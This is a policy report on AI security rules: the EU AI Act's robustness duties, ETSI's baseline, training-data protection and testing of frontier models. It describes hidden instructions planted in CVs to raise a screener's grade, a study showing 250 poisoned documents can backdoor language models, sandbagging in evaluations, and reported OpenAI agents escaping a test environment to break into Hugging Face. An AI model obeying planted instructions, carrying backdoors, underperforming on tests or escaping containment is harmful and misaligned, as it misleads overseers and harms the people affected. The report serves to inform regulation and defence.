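CEN-CENELEC promises "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal, but the contents page gives some reason for doubt. The measures take up about twelve pages and the tests about three, and "Acceptance criteria" shares a page with three other subclauses. That leaves hardly any room for a pass mark for each attack on each type of system, so providers will probably have to set and justify their own limits. The introduction also allows providers to use alternative measures when a technique is not reasonably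 attainable, if they explain this in the technical documentation.

This flexibility is understandable because the standard has to cover both medical devices and CV-screening software, especially as most defences lack proof that they work. It also means that two vendors could follow the standard and accept very different attack success rates.

The Act also has a gap on organisational measures. Paragraph 4 requires them against accidents, but paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions against attacks. The draft's scope includes both technical and organisational measures, though the annex that lists organisational controls is only advisory.

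### The CV screener from legal phrase to evidence

Suppose the vendor wants to show that hidden instructions do not work on its system. It converts every CV into an image of the page and reads the text from that, so words a recruiter could not see never reach the model. Testers who know about this defence take 1,000 CVs that the system graded "no match" and add instructions to them, some invisible and some in very small print.

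| Step | What the vendor does | What settles it in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal phrase | Finds that Article 15(5) covers inputs designed to make a model err | The Act, once the duty applies |
| Threat | Describes an applicant with no inside access who wants a higher grade | No published standard; the draft defines the attack |
| Test | Counts how many of 1,000 altered CVs receive a higher grade | No published standard; the draft has a clause on adversarial testing |
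| Pass criterion | Accepts a success rate of up to 3% | Nothing |
| Evidence | Files the threat, the test design, the results and the reasons for the 3% limit | Partly settled: the Act requires technical documentation, but no published standard specifies the evidence for an attack test |

If 23 of the CVs receive a higher grade, the attack success rate is 2.3% and the system passes. But with a sample of 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1.5% to 3.4%. An assessor who required the whole range to be below 3% would fail the system.

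The rate also applies to a single attempt. If an applicant could submit ten different versions and each had an independent 2.3% chance, the chance that at least one would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.023)¹⁰ ≈ 0.21

or about 21%. The vendor might reasonably report either figure, and no published standard tells it which one to use.

The vendor must also check how the defence affects honest applicants. Reading text from a picture introduces errors, and some of the defences Mu and colleagues tested on CV screening increased wrongful rejections. The vendor has to record such trade-offs in the technical documentation. Nolte and colleagues do not expect a standard to prescribe a balance between accuracy and robustness, so the vendor will have to choose one and justify it.

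The employer, as deployer, must also take technical and organisational measures to use the system according to its instructions, which cover cybersecurity measures. The developer of the underlying language model may have its own duties under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. If the vendor replaces that model with a newer one, the test results for the old model are weak evidence about the new system.

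### Evidence from the Cyber Resilience Act

A vendor may be able to reuse some evidence of compliance with another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act of 2024. That law sets security requirements for products with digital elements, meaning hardware and software, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that meets the requirements issues an EU declaration of conformity. Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the declaration covers them.

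A declaration that covered only passwords, encryption and updates would not help the vendor deal with hidden instructions. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the manufacturer's risk assessment should also consider AI-specific weaknesses. Even a thorough declaration covers only cybersecurity, so the vendor must still demonstrate accuracy and resistance to accidents separately. A screener offered only as a website may also fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, which regulates products.

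The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, was meant to make this rule easier to find by repeating it in the AI Act, without changing how the two laws interact.

A certificate under the EU's 2019 Cybersecurity Act can similarly count towards compliance with Article 15 for the requirements it covers. But that law treats both accidental and deliberate causes of harm as cyberthreats, while the AI Act separates them. Nolte and colleagues warn that this mismatch could cause confusion about what a certificate proves.

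### One cited standard, on quality management

CEN and CENELEC have so far completed one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers how a provider sets up, runs and maintains its internal procedures for quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard in support of the Act and part of a broader suite. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), providers that follow it gain a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. The presumption does not extend to the robustness and cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, and a vendor with excellent testing and record-keeping procedures could still sell a model that follows hidden instructions.

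As of early December 2026, publication of the cybersecurity standard was planned for 12 January 2027. The Commission must then assess the standard before citing it. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the adoption of EN 18286 to 12 July 2026 and its entry into force as a harmonised standard to 14 October. If the cybersecurity standard is published on schedule and also takes three months to enter into force, providers will have it in April 2027, less than eight months before the first new deadline. Comments from the enquiry could easily cause further delay.

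Robustness has no cited standard either. CEN and CENELEC are preparing a separate framework on trustworthiness. Its first part, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), covers logging, and its second part covers accuracy and robustness. ETSI, a third European standards body, has published a security baseline for AI, EN 304 223, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15.

### The argument over the delay

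The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Parliament and the Council adopted the regulation on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties would have begun.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
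| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay mainly to the late arrival of standards and other guidance and of the national authorities that would supervise companies. They argue that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much to justify keeping the original date. A vendor in August 2026 would have had to guess what "appropriate" meant, build a system around the guess, and perhaps rebuild it once the standard appeared. Authorities in different countries might also have interpreted the word differently.

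However, providers can comply with the law without a harmonised standard, which is only a convenience for them. The vendor could have tested its screener in 2026 with published methods and documented the results, much as the draft standard will probably require. Applicants must now wait another 16 months for the protection. The standards bodies had already missed their April 2025 deadline, and postponing the duty reduces the pressure on them to finish.

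The delay also exempts more systems. The AI Act has a grace period for systems already on the market when the high-risk duties begin. Under the Omnibus, a system qualifies if the provider sold or put into service the first unit of its type and model before the duties begin. A vendor that launches its screener in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it to private employers afterwards without meeting Article 15, as long as the design does not change significantly.

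This rule suits a machine manufactured in identical copies, but it is harder to apply to a model that the vendor retrains every month, because retraining may or may not count as a change of design. It could also discourage security improvements, since a vendor that redesigns its system to stop a new attack might lose the exemption.

There is a strong case for delaying the pass criterion, which no one has settled, but a much weaker one for delaying the duties to describe threats, run tests and keep records. Legislators could have started with those duties but postponed all the requirements for high-risk systems together. The new dates are at least fixed, so Article 15 will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again.

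The Omnibus also applies Article 15 to fewer systems. An AI component that only assists users or improves efficiency no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. Machinery moves to its own sectoral law, and the Commission must add matching AI requirements to that law that apply by August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission can limit Article 15 where existing product law protects people at least as well.

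### Who decides what is appropriate

If the standard determines what counts as enough protection, the people who write it have considerable influence over the law. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that monitors lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and open the committees' minutes and working papers to the public. It relied on a 2016 judgment, *James Elliott Construction*, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law.

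The European Commission replied that standardisation is a private activity based on consensus. It accepts a duty to monitor the work in detail and to check each standard before citing it, but it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

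These checks help catch a standard that contradicts the Act. They are less suited to catching one that is lawful but lenient, because the word "appropriate" permits a wide range of pass marks. The Commission had also told the campaigners that the department responsible held no documents showing the experts' affiliations. The Commission therefore could not use its own files to confirm or refute the claim that large companies dominate, although the standards bodies must report to it every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society.

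In April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked for a meeting with the Commission. Anjinho (2026) wanted to know whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents. Her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards properly. But Anjinho urged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made several suggestions.

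Outsiders can currently learn little about the standards being drafted. ETUC says that all ongoing AI standards projects are confidential, and the full text of the cybersecurity draft is available only for purchase. An organisation that represents job applicants would have to join a committee or buy the draft to learn how much manipulation of a CV screener the standard permits. Openness does have drawbacks for the standards bodies, since companies may speak less freely if competitors and journalists can read the minutes, and the bodies earn money from selling standards.

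The Commission proposed wider reforms of standard-setting in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, they include free access to standards developed under EU law, new transparency duties for the standards bodies, and clearer rules for "common specifications", which can be used when standards are not ready. The Commission expects the average development time to fall from six years to four. Even that would have been too slow for the AI Act's original timetable, because standards requested in 2023 would not have been ready until 2027. Parliament and the Council have yet to adopt the proposal.

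## Security baselines and the protection of training data, 2023 to 2026

ETSI adopted EN 304 223, its security baseline for AI, on 8 December 2025. The standard covers several of the attacks listed in Article 15 of the AI Act, including data poisoning, and gives more detail than the Act on how companies should protect training data. It is voluntary and sets no thresholds for passing. Anyone can download it for free, whereas outsiders have to buy the draft of the EU's cybersecurity standard.

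### From joint guidelines to a European standard

In November 2023 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published joint guidelines for secure AI development. The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, then drafted a code of practice and asked for comments. DSIT's *Government Response on Cyber Security for AI* reports 123 replies, mostly from organisations. About 80% of respondents supported the ministry's plan, and between 83% and 90% supported each of the 12 draft principles.

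The UK government published its *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* on 31 January 2025. DSIT (2025) announced the same day that it would submit the code to ETSI as the basis for a global standard and later update the code to match that standard. ETSI published a technical specification in April, which Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI* describes as 13 principles divided into 72 smaller ones. Eight months later ETSI turned it into a European standard. The bodies writing standards for the AI Act have taken much longer, though ETSI started from a finished text.

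ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) assigns most duties to three groups. Developers create or adapt a model, system operators build it into their own organisation, and data custodians keep the data intact and control who may use it. In the CV-screening example, the vendor is the developer and the employer is the system operator. A staffing agency that supplied old CVs for training would be a data custodian, and so would the employer if it supplied its own.

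### Thirteen principles, and how much of them is new

| Phase | Principle | Ordinary security | New for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Awareness | Security training for staff | Training on attacks against models |
| Design | 2. Secure design | Checks on outside suppliers; minimal permissions | Resistance to adversarial attacks; an audit trail for datasets, models and prompts |
| Design | 3. Threats and risks | Regular threat analysis | Poisoning and attacks that extract training data; risks from model functions nobody needs |
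| Design | 4. Human responsibility | Little | Outputs that people can check; working human oversight |
| Development | 5. Assets | Inventory, version control, recovery plans | Checks on training data, repeated when the model learns from feedback; protection of weights |
| Development | 6. Infrastructure | Access control, vulnerability disclosure, incident plans | Limits on how fast outsiders can query a model |
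| Development | 7. Supply chain | Secure sourcing of software | Fresh evaluations of ready-made models |
| Development | 8. Documentation | Records of design; hashes of components | Records of where training data came from; logs of prompt changes |
| Development | 9. Testing | Security tests before release | Checks on whether outputs reveal training data or give users unintended influence |
| Deployment | 10. Communication | News of updates; help after incidents | Notice if users' data will retrain the model; its likely failures |
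| Maintenance | 11. Updates | Patches | New security tests after a major model update |
| Maintenance | 12. Monitoring | Logs of system and user actions | A watch for gradual changes in the model's behaviour |
| End of life | 13. Disposal | Secure deletion of data | Secure disposal of the model |

Much of the ETSI standard is conventional security, with models, prompts and training data added to the list of things to protect. A company with a good security programme would learn little from it about access control or incident plans, but would have more work to do on data records and on testing what information a model's answers reveal. The standard requires developers to supply patches only "where possible", and to have a contingency plan for when they cannot.

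The provisions include both requirements, which ETSI marks with "shall", and recommendations, which it marks with "should". Developers must record how they obtained public training data, but ETSI only recommends recording the web address and date, without which developers might be unable to trace a poisoned page. They must put every released model through a security assessment, but ETSI only recommends hiring independent testers. A vendor could therefore meet every requirement after testing its own product by its own methods.

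In much stronger language, ETSI requires developers and operators to ensure that systems can "withstand" adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures. It sets no attack success rate at which a system fails this requirement, and it accepts elsewhere that AI systems will carry a higher level of risk even after a company has applied its controls. Operators may also consider cost and their own risk tolerance when choosing those controls.

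The standard gives prompt injection surprisingly little coverage for a document published in late 2025. Its introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks particular to AI, but none of the provisions names it. An instruction hidden in a CV, for example, would fall under the general wording about adversarial attacks and unintended influence.

### Who has to follow the baseline

The UK code is voluntary for companies. The ETSI standard creates a duty for national standards bodies, not companies. These bodies had until 30 September 2026 to endorse it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EVS, 2025), the Estonian body's catalogue entry for the standard, lists no related EU directive or regulation.

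A contract can make the standard binding. A developer or operator must investigate an outside provider before working with it, and ETSI recommends checking that the provider also follows the standard. The employer could require compliance in its contract with the CV-screening vendor and refuse to pay if the vendor didn't comply. Both sides could refer to ETSI's separate guidance on assessing conformity in a dispute. Small employers rarely have the bargaining power to add such terms, so the standard will probably spread first through large customers.

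The US military is one such customer. Under section 1513 of the defence policy act for 2026, enacted on 18 December 2025, the Secretary of Defense must write a security framework for AI and change the procurement rules so that contractors have to follow it. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025), the framework must cover data poisoning in the supply chain, tampering, and the theft of AI systems or data. It applies to model weights and training data as well as software. The strictest level, for the most capable systems, must give protection similar to that of national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI development.

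Crowell & Moring note in *CMMC for AI?* that Congress set no deadline for the framework or for the contractors' duties. Congress wanted the framework to build on existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which defence contractors show that they meet ordinary security requirements. On 13 July 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, suspended the second phase of CMMC four months before it was due to start and began reviewing the whole scheme to reduce bureaucracy. Contractors must still assess themselves under the first phase. The AI framework may therefore have to build on a scheme whose future is uncertain.

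Congress also told the Pentagon to draw on NIST's security publications. The main one is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security and privacy controls from which organisations choose the ones that suit their systems. Since August 2025, NIST has been working on "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to AI. It proposed five, covering generative AI such as chatbots, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. The CV screener might need both the generative and predictive overlays, since it uses a language model to make predictions about people.

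As of early December 2026, NIST had not finished any of the overlays. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI from January 2026. The most visible change since then is the project's name, which changed because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directed agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". For developers, NIST (2025) planned to map its existing controls to its guidance on secure development and misuse, "resources pending". Organisations may adopt as many or as few of NIST's suggestions as they like.

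Until Article 15 applies, China's chatbot standard comes closest to a compulsory check on training data.

### How a company protects its training data

The most detailed advice from Western governments on securing AI data is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) only "encouraged" defence firms, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review that advice.

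Suppose the CV vendor buys 400,000 old CVs, with recruiters' decisions, from a staffing agency. If it followed the guidance and ETSI's standard, it would do roughly the following:

1. **Record the source.** The vendor notes who supplied the CVs, when and how. It keeps these notes, and every later change to the data, in a signed log that allows additions but no edits.
2. **Hash and sign the files.** It computes a hash of the dataset on arrival and signs it. Whoever later corrects a CV signs the new version, and the old one stays on file. Before each training run, software checks that the stored data still match their signatures. If they don't, the vendor stops the run and audits the database.
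3. **Screen the contents.** Software removes duplicates and looks for statistical oddities, such as a group of weak CVs that share an unusual phrase and all received the top grade.
4. **Restrict access.** The vendor encrypts the CVs and limits access to staff who need them. NSA advises giving a system's outputs the same classification as its inputs, so a list of applicants' grades would need as much protection as the CVs.
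5. **Separate the training environment.** Private training data may be present only on the systems used for development and training. Someone who broke into the vendor's public website would not find the CVs there.
6. **Protect the weights.** The vendor guards confidential weights in proportion to the risk and limits how fast customers can query the model, which makes copying it harder. It also gives employers a hash of each component, so that they can check that nobody altered the model on its way to them.
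7. **Delete what it no longer needs.** The vendor erases old drives by a secure method and involves the data custodian before it disposes of a dataset or model.

These steps protect well against an intruder who changes the data after they arrive, but much less against poison that was already there. A hash proves that a file has stayed the same, so a poisoned CV signed on arrival will pass every later check. NSA also advises buyers to demand a certificate that a dataset or ready-made model contains no *known* compromised data, but an honest supplier could sign one without having noticed the poison.

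Similarly, deleting the CVs does not erase what a model has learned from them, and an attacker may still be able to extract some of it. To prevent this, the vendor would have to withdraw the model or retrain it without those CVs.

NSA's advice on monitoring is weaker. The agency suggests that slow changes in a model's performance usually come from "data drift", meaning that real-world data has come to differ from the training data, while sudden changes more likely indicate an attack. This is a reasonable starting point for an investigation, but an attacker could poison the data gradually, and a backdoor may not affect performance until someone uses its trigger.

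### Data from the open web

The staffing agency can identify where its CVs came from, but developers of large language models collect most of their text from websites they don't control. The NSA treats poisoning of those websites as a practical threat, even from attackers with little money or skill.

Some public datasets are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the content, so the content may change between the curator's check and a developer's download. The NSA reports that an attacker could often spend about $1,000, and in some cases $60, to gain control of enough of such a dataset to poison it. Publishing a hash of every item is an effective defense, because the developer can discard any item that no longer matches. This also discards items that changed innocently, for example because a website compressed its pictures again.

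Wikipedia publishes copies of its pages twice a month, and malicious edits made just before a copy is taken may be included before volunteers notice them. An analysis cited by the NSA found that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. The NSA recommends that Wikipedia copy its pages in a random order, or freeze edits long enough for volunteers to review them. It concedes that this relies on reviewers who can recognise a malicious edit.

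Text that a developer's own software gathers from across the web is harder still to protect, because no curator has checked an original version that could be hashed. The NSA suggests trusting information only if it appears on many different sites. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check such data properly not to use it for now. It calls filtering a "best-effort endeavor" for developers of large models and considers it impractical to prescribe precise methods.

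### How few documents a poisoner needs

Researchers had usually assumed that a poisoner needed to control a certain percentage of the training data. If so, larger models would be safer, since even 0.1% of a very large dataset is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*.

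The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The amount of training text grew in proportion to model size, so the largest models received more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They judged the attack's success by the increase in perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 meant the text was noticeably degraded.

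The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but did not work with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

Reading a random sample of the data can show roughly how much of it is generally bad, but would almost never reveal a deliberate attack this small. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the clean ones were the same length, the 260 billion tokens used for the largest model would be about 155 million documents. A reviewer who read 4,000 of them, the minimum in China's chatbot standard, would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing a poisoned document, and would have to read about 430,000 for a 50% chance.

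The study does not show that 250 web pages could corrupt a chatbot people use today. Gibberish is easy to filter out, and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Developers also train models further before release to make them helpful and safe, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive this training. In a separate experiment with a backdoor that switched the model's language, further training on clean data slowly weakened the effect. The team tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the minimum needed could rise somewhat with model size without the main experiment detecting it.

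The CV vendor should probably worry more about the team's results on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger and refuse the rest. The model behaved normally when the trigger was absent. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The vendor would therefore gain little protection from buying a larger batch of CVs.

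### When screening and dilution fall short

These results conflict with a recommendation that NSA and its partners had published five months earlier. They advised developers with only a few poisoned samples to add more clean data, to "outnumber" those samples and make the model "forget" them. Souly and colleagues used very few poisoned samples in their experiments, and the extra clean data did not stop the attack.

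*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments on small models that poisoned data with little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer adds clean, contrasting data. An auditor who tested each dataset separately could approve both and miss the backdoor created by combining them.

According to Infobae's *Anthropic logró que Claude escribiera textos "inocentes" sobre apicultura y lucha libre* (2026), Anthropic reported in October 2026 that training data can pass an automated safety screen and still make a model misbehave. However, the AI model that wrote the data had full access to the screen, which most real attackers would not have.

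Screening is still worthwhile because it catches careless attacks and much accidental rubbish, but a developer gains more from limiting who can contribute data. This is feasible for a vendor supplied by one staffing agency, but much less so for a company that trains on the web.

Both also need good records because, according to ETSI's standard, developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. If the staffing agency reports in 2027 that someone tampered with its files, a vendor with a complete log can look up which of its models were trained on those 400,000 CVs, withdraw them and retrain without the batch, instead of having to suspect every model it has sold.

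## Adversarial testing duties for the most capable models, 2024 to 2026

Because developers may not discover poisoned data until after training, they also need to test the finished model. In the EU, the developers of the most capable models have had to do so since August 2025, more than two years before the testing duties for high-risk systems begin. The closest US equivalents, in California and New York, require companies to publish and follow a safety policy but let them choose the tests.

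### Article 55 of the AI Act

Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model and the computers that hold it, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's revoked executive order.

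The robustness tests in Article 15 would check whether a job applicant can trick a CV screener into giving a higher grade, while testing under Article 55 checks whether the screener's underlying language model could cause large-scale harm, for instance by helping someone attack a power grid. The company that built the screener has no duties under Article 55 unless it also provides such a model.

Article 55 doesn't specify how many attacks a tester must try, how many may succeed, or whether the tester must come from outside the company. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) answers some of these questions in its chapter on safety and security. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

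The code is voluntary, but its signatories commit to assessing four risks for every model:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

They must also look for other systemic risks that their particular model might pose.

### When signatories must test

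During development, signatories run light checks, which can be automated, at points they choose, such as a certain stage of training. They must complete a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. They repeat it if something seriously undermines their reasons for considering the model safe, such as an incident or a new tool that makes the model more capable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

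Suppose a company plans to release its most capable model yet on 1 March 2027. Ignoring public holidays, its timetable could look like this:

| Date in 2027 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 4 to 29 January | Keeps a public call for outside evaluators open for 20 business days |
| 1 to 26 February | Has the model evaluated, using the code's suggested minimum of 20 business days |
| By 15 February | Confirms its framework, a document describing how it manages systemic risks |
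| 1 March | Releases the model and gives the AI Office a full report |
| By 22 March | Delivers the full report, if the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith and it has already sent an interim one |
| By 1 September | Updates the report, unless the model has not changed or another exception applies |

A full assessment at market release comes late, because a model can do damage before then. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the models involved included one OpenAI had not released. The code requires signatories to manage risks throughout development, but the light checks before release do not have to meet its standards for full evaluations.

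### How thorough the tests must be

Full evaluations must be reproducible, and their results must hold outside the laboratory. Testers must try at least as hard to bring out the model's dangerous abilities as someone seeking to misuse it would, for instance by giving it tools, more computing time or further training. They must also guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately performs badly in a test. If the company relies on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, testers must attack those too.

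Samwald and colleagues also say that suitable qualifications for testers include a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field. Where appropriate, they add, testers should be able to examine the model's internal calculations and its written reasoning, and to use the version with the fewest safeguards. A test of only the public version could show that the model refuses to help with a weapon, but not what it could do if someone removed its safeguards.

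The EU code has no pass mark comparable to the one in China's chatbot standard, under which a model fails if more than 10% of its tested answers are bad. Under the EU code, each company defines levels of dangerous capability, decides what safeguards each level needs, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. It must include a safety margin, and it may not proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable. Two companies could therefore find the same ability in their models and reach opposite decisions about whether to proceed.

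Competition could also lower the standard. Under a "marginal-risk" clause, a company may consider releasing an unsafe model if its competitors have begun to do so. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that a company could use such a clause only in exceptional circumstances, with suitable evidence and procedural safeguards.

### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

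The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* describes the first draft of the code, under which the AI Office and other outsiders would have tested models before release. The final version still requires qualified, independent evaluators in addition to the company's own team, with two exceptions.

A company does not need outside evaluators for a risk if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must have no known features that would materially increase the risk. The reference can be a model released before July 2025, even though its developer did not have to test it to the code's standards. Models have improved so much since then that few flagship models are likely to qualify on that basis, but many smaller ones could.

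The company can also proceed without outside evaluators if it searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office how it met the conditions. This exception is harder to police because the company sets the fee and the schedule, so it could make an unattractive offer and truthfully report that nobody suitable had accepted.

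After releasing a model, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is similarly safe or safer. They promise not to sue evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally cannot delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. These protections are valuable because outside researchers who find a fault in a company's product otherwise have reason to fear legal action.

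### The security goal for model weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the company's filters and train away its refusals. The code therefore requires signatories to set a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to guard against. These must include outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any others the company expects, given what the model can do. A company that does not expect attackers who work for a state could leave them out, but it would have to defend that choice to the AI Office.

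Most of the measures are conventional, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, strong encryption, limits on physical access, and background checks on staff who might reach the weights. Signatories must also take measures that apply only to AI, such as isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves out and checking training data for tampering. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

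The security commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief could download the better model instead. But the commitment also includes measures against models that escape or that sabotage their own training, and a better public model does not make those measures unnecessary.

### What the AI Office learns

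Signatories give the AI Office their framework and a report on each model, unredacted unless national security law requires otherwise. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. It must include all relevant test results, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and any available reports from outside evaluators. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Companies need to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

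The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. Signatories have two days to report that their model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, so poor monitoring delays the deadline.

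### Who signed

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, calling the copyright rules an overreach. Meta did not sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

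Meta still has to comply with the law. Under Article 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a harmonised standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Signing the code makes it easier to prove compliance, but Samwald and colleagues specify that adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence.

### The first four months of enforcement

The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself and restrict their sale. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*, a panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office, whose lead scientific adviser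 is Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two kinds. One went to companies that the Commission has not named and covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. A company that gives incorrect or misleading answers risks a fine.

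Insiders can now report problems to the AI Office anonymously. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes another channel for companies that build on someone else's model. For example, the vendor of a CV screener could use this channel to complain that its supplier had not tested the underlying model.

On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). No fine or recall under Article 55 was publicly known by early December.

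Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that researchers and campaigners urged the Commission to use its powers early because the first months would shape enforcement for years. A slow start may still be reasonable, since the AI Office must examine the companies' reports before it can show that their testing was inadequate. The Office also faces political pressure from President Trump, who threatened the EU over an earlier fine on Google.

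### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to a California Legislature analysis, these large developers must write, publish and comply with a framework for handling catastrophic risks.

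According to DLA Piper (2025), the framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which a model's abilities would pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards, the use of outside assessors, and the protection of unreleased weights. When a developer releases a new model, it must also publish a report in which it summarises its risk assessments and discloses whether outsiders took part. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. Under the EU code, developers would generally not have to report those risks until the model's release.

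SB 53 therefore assumes that companies assess their models in some way, but does not require adversarial testing. If a company promises monthly red teaming in its framework, it has to carry it out, and California can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law may encourage vaguer promises, such as "appropriate evaluation", because they carry much less risk of a penalty. However, companies must publish their promises, so customers and journalists can notice the vagueness.

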